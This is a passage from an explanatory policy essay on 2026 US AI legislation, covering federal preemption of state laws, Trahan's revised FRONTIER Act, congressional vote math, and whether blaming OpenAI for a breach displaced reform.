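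Trump's remark about existing powers comes closest to the argument that Bruce Watzman, the coal industry's lobbyist, made after Upper Big Branch. The government had used such powers in June, when the Commerce Department temporarily blocked access to Anthropic's new models through export controls. But Trump claimed those powers over AI companies in general. He didn't say that OpenAI was reckless and the others were fine, and if he thinks the danger is a hoax, he has no reason to blame one company for it. Lieu drew the opposite conclusion from the action against Anthropic and cited it as a reason for his bill.

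Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, divides people who otherwise want regulation. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports immediate criticism from Public Citizen, among others. Lieu and the other leaders of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not even serve as the basis for a productive discussion. Later that month, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. Public Citizen, which was among the loudest in blaming OpenAI in July, had therefore already objected to a central part of the most developed federal bill for reasons unrelated to OpenAI.

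Technology companies want one national standard instead of fifty state ones. Matt Schruers, who runs a trade group for them, argues that conflicting state rules burden small businesses most. That is a fair complaint about AI rules in general but a weak one about frontier laws, which don't apply to small businesses. The industry has also overreached before. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

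On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that she hadn't released the full text. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also require more incident reports, and audits of work in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

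Other obstacles were more mundane. By mid-September no bill had enough support, and the House was about to recess until after the election. John Thune, who had resisted the rail safety bill, was working on an AI bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar but wasn't sure it would advance. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told Semafor that passing an AI bill before the election was "impossible" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress' AI safety window is closing*). He planned to ask the Senate to approve a narrower measure, a kill switch that the companies themselves would control.

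Blaming OpenAI did not create these obstacles to reform. The president's opposition to state laws, the quarrel over preemption and the shortage of votes predate the breach, and the fear of falling behind China would be just as strong if every developer had been equally at fault. Most legislators who attacked OpenAI wanted a law, and most who opposed one didn't mention the company. However, the breach has tested only the early steps by which blame might displace reform. OpenAI hasn't pleaded guilty to anything or paid a large settlement, so nobody has yet had the chance to declare the matter closed.

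Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat supports a bill, they'll need four Republican senators to end debate on it. They would need 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republican representatives to override a Trump veto. Trahan's new version should please the Democrats who disliked the old one, but Obernolte, her Republican co-author, hasn't agreed to it.
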